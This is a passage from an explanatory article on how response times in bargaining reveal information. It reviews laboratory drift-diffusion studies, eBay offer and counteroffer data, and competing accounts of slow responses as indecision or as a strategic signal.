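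The visible times still reflected the buyers' surplus, so the students were far from the equilibrium in which speed reveals nothing. They may have had too little practice, or been unable to decide faster without making too many mistakes.

One result fits the simple DDM poorly. In the hidden rounds, buyers with values above 75 rejected more slowly the higher their value was. Many of these rejections were probably mistakes. Without a starting bias, mistakes in the simple DDM are as fast as correct choices, so buyers far above their point of indifference should have been quick even when they rejected by mistake. A falling boundary could explain the slow mistakes, as it can in individual choice.

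Chen, Zhao and Thonemann (2023), in *The Value of Response Time Information in Supply Chain Bargaining*, found similar effects on earnings over more rounds of bargaining. Retailers proposed wholesale prices to suppliers, who alone knew their production costs. When retailers could see how long suppliers took to answer, they made lower first proposals and paid lower prices in the end. Suppliers earned less, but the two sides together earned more. Retailers may have started lower because they had less to lose by doing so when they could learn from the speed of a rejection.

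### Offers on eBay

In these experiments, students had seconds to decide about goods whose values the experimenter had just assigned. In *Deliberation during online bargaining reveals strategic information*, Cotet, Zhao and Krajbich (2025) looked for the same patterns among people selling their own goods on eBay. Sellers there can list an item at a fixed price and invite lower offers. They then have 48 hours to accept an offer, reject it or make a counteroffer.

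Cotet and colleagues analysed 1.02 million exchanges from 2012 and 2013. The median time to accept fell from 2 hours for offers of 20% of the list price to 0.8 hours for offers of the full price. The median time to reject rose from 1.3 hours for the lowest offers to 1.8 hours for offers of 70%. Buyers behaved similarly when they received counteroffers. Their median rejection time was about 3 hours when the seller had barely lowered the price and 5.6 hours when the seller had lowered it to match the buyer's offer.

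Attractive items might receive better offers and also have busier sellers, so Cotet and colleagues also ran an experiment. They posed as buyers of trading cards and made 3,586 offers to 200 sellers, varying the offer size in random order. Sellers again accepted higher offers faster, and the estimated effect was the same as in the older data. The effect on rejections was about the same size as in the older data, but it was significant only when the researchers counted expired offers as very slow rejections.

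The link between offer quality and response time is weaker for rejections, which matter more to a buyer because an acceptance ends the bargaining. Among 1,127 sellers with many recorded decisions, 69% accepted better offers faster, but only 53% rejected better offers more slowly. A buyer can therefore learn little about most sellers from a single rejection time.

Response time does contain some information. Sellers who had taken longer to reject a first offer were more likely to accept the same buyer's second offer, controlling for its size, as we would expect if they had found the first offer tempting. But buyers made a second offer only about 10% of the time, and those who did may have had reasons to think the seller would accept.

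Buyers were slightly less likely to make another offer after a slow rejection, the opposite of what Cotet and colleagues had predicted. Those who had waited longer were no more likely to try another seller of similar goods, and the effect was no stronger for goods that people tend to buy on impulse. One remaining possibility is that buyers who are unsure what an item is worth see a quick rejection as a sign that it is valuable.

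### Did the sellers have a plan?

In game theory, a strategy is a plan for what a player will do in every situation that could arise. A seller who plans to accept any offer of at least $70 and reject the rest could answer an offer of $69 as quickly as an offer of $10. Cotet and colleagues conclude from the response times that most people on eBay have no such plan and evaluate offers as they arrive. They add that 62% of sellers did not use eBay's tools for accepting or rejecting offers automatically, although some may not have known about the tools.

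The response times are good evidence that sellers are not just applying a minimum price. A seller with a minimum of $70 may need a moment longer to reject $69 than $10, but not half an hour longer. If sellers dealt with their most attractive offers first, they would accept good offers sooner, but they would also reject them sooner, and in the data they reject them more slowly.

Sellers may also have answered slowly because they were waiting for better offers. Cotet and colleagues excluded exchanges in which another buyer made an offer, so in the remaining ones, sellers should have become more willing to accept as time passed without a new offer. But for offers between 60% and 90% of the list price, slower answers were more often rejections, and only 0.13% of acceptances came in the last hour before the deadline.

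Cotet and colleagues also fitted a DDM to 512 sellers. It reproduced their choices and response times well, including their quick responses when they accepted very low offers or rejected very high ones. More experienced sellers had lower boundaries, and their drifts favoured acceptance more. In an extended version, the drift moved towards rejection when more people were watching the item and towards acceptance the longer it had gone unsold.

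This fit is limited evidence that sellers deliberated for hours, because a seller who answers after seven hours may have spent them asleep and decided in a minute. The model allows for this by letting non-decision time vary with the time of day and, in some versions, with the size of the offer. Interruptions, rather than the weighing of evidence, could then account for part of the link between offers and response times.

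A complete plan can also specify when to answer. A seller might decide in advance to wait two hours before rejecting a fairly good offer, so as not to seem eager. Her response times would then depend on the offer even though she had decided everything beforehand.

### Delay as a message

Fong and Waisman (2025), in *The Effects of Delay in Bargaining*, interpret delays on eBay as strategic. They draw on Peter Cramton's 1992 model, in which neither side knows the other's value and people delay to show that they are in no hurry to trade.

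Delay can be a credible signal because waiting costs an eager person more. Suppose two sellers could each get $60 for a camera that one values at $20 and the other at $50. If waiting a day reduces the gain from a sale by 5%, it costs the first seller $2 and the second 50 cents. A long delay therefore suggests that the seller has little to gain, and a buyer who sees one should expect a hard bargain.

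Fong and Waisman used the same eBay data but studied only counteroffers, 7.5 million from sellers and 1.9 million from buyers. Comparing slow and fast counteroffers directly would be misleading, because an item's condition, for example, could affect both the delay and the reply. They therefore predicted each delay from the same person's delay in an earlier negotiation with a different opponent over a different item, since someone who is rarely online in a given week will be slow in both.

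By their estimates, doubling a seller's delay lowers the chance that the buyer makes another counteroffer by 1.1 percentage points, from an average of 26%, and raises the chance that the buyer declines by 1.3 points. Doubling a buyer's delay lowers the chance that the seller makes another counteroffer by 1.5 points and raises the chance that the seller accepts by 0.9 points. (Fong and Waisman report larger figures, such as 1.7 points for the first effect, because they treat the coefficient on the natural logarithm of delay as the effect of doubling it.)

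These estimates measure how people react to delay but don't explain why the other side delays. The method isolates delays unrelated to the item, such as when someone is away from the computer. A buyer may treat such a delay as a signal even if the seller didn't intend one. Fong and Waisman acknowledge that they cannot tell whether anyone delays strategically.

They offer two further pieces of evidence for signalling. Sellers took longer to make counteroffers when their list prices were high compared with those of similar items, and buyers took longer when their first offers were low, as we would expect if reluctant traders wait longer. Delays of more than six hours also had less effect when the original offer had arrived between midnight and 5 a.m., when the recipient was probably asleep. But a buyer who makes an offer at 2 a.m. then goes to bed too and may hardly notice the wait. The weaker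 effect could therefore also mean that delays normally matter because buyers lose interest while they wait.

Fong and Waisman criticise the analysis by Cotet and colleagues as purely descriptive. The criticism is fair for buyers' reactions to slow rejections, because nobody randomised the rejection times, but it is not fair for the trading-card experiment.

After a slow rejection, a slightly better offer might succeed if the seller was undecided, as in one account, but probably won't if the seller was showing reluctance, as in the other. An eager buyer who wants to seem less interested should answer quickly in Konovalov and Krajbich's laboratory game but wait in Cramton's model. A slow answer couldn't show patience in the laboratory game, because every round lasted 11 seconds.

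| Finding on eBay | Slow people are undecided | Slow people are signalling reluctance |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers accept better offers faster and reject them more slowly | Explains both | Needs a further assumption about how delay should vary with the offer |
| Slow rejecters more often accept a second offer | Explains it | Predicts the opposite |
| Buyers are less likely to continue after a delay | Predicts the opposite if buyers interpret delays correctly | Explains it |
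| Sellers with relatively high list prices take longer to make counteroffers | No clear prediction | Explains it |
| 13.7% of successful negotiations take three or more offers | No prediction | Conflicts with Cramton's model, which allows at most two |

Both accounts could be partly right. Sellers may be slow because they are undecided or busy, while buyers assume the sellers are unwilling to compromise. Buyers could also lose interest without drawing any conclusion about the seller.

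Better data could separate these explanations. A record of when each seller first opened an offer would show whether a slow seller was away or deliberating. eBay could also hold some answers until a fixed time and tell both sides in advance. Sellers would then have no reason to delay in order to send a signal, so if they still took longer to reject better offers, that would be strong evidence that they were undecided.

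Few real buyers return after a rejection, so researchers could pose as buyers and follow every rejection with a second offer of a randomly chosen size. If slow rejecters still accepted the second offer more often, buyers would have good reason to treat a slow rejection as encouraging. To find out how buyers interpret a delay, researchers could ask them, after a quick or slow rejection, to guess the lowest price the seller would take. If their guesses didn't depend on the delay but they still gave up more often after a long one, they would probably just be losing interest.
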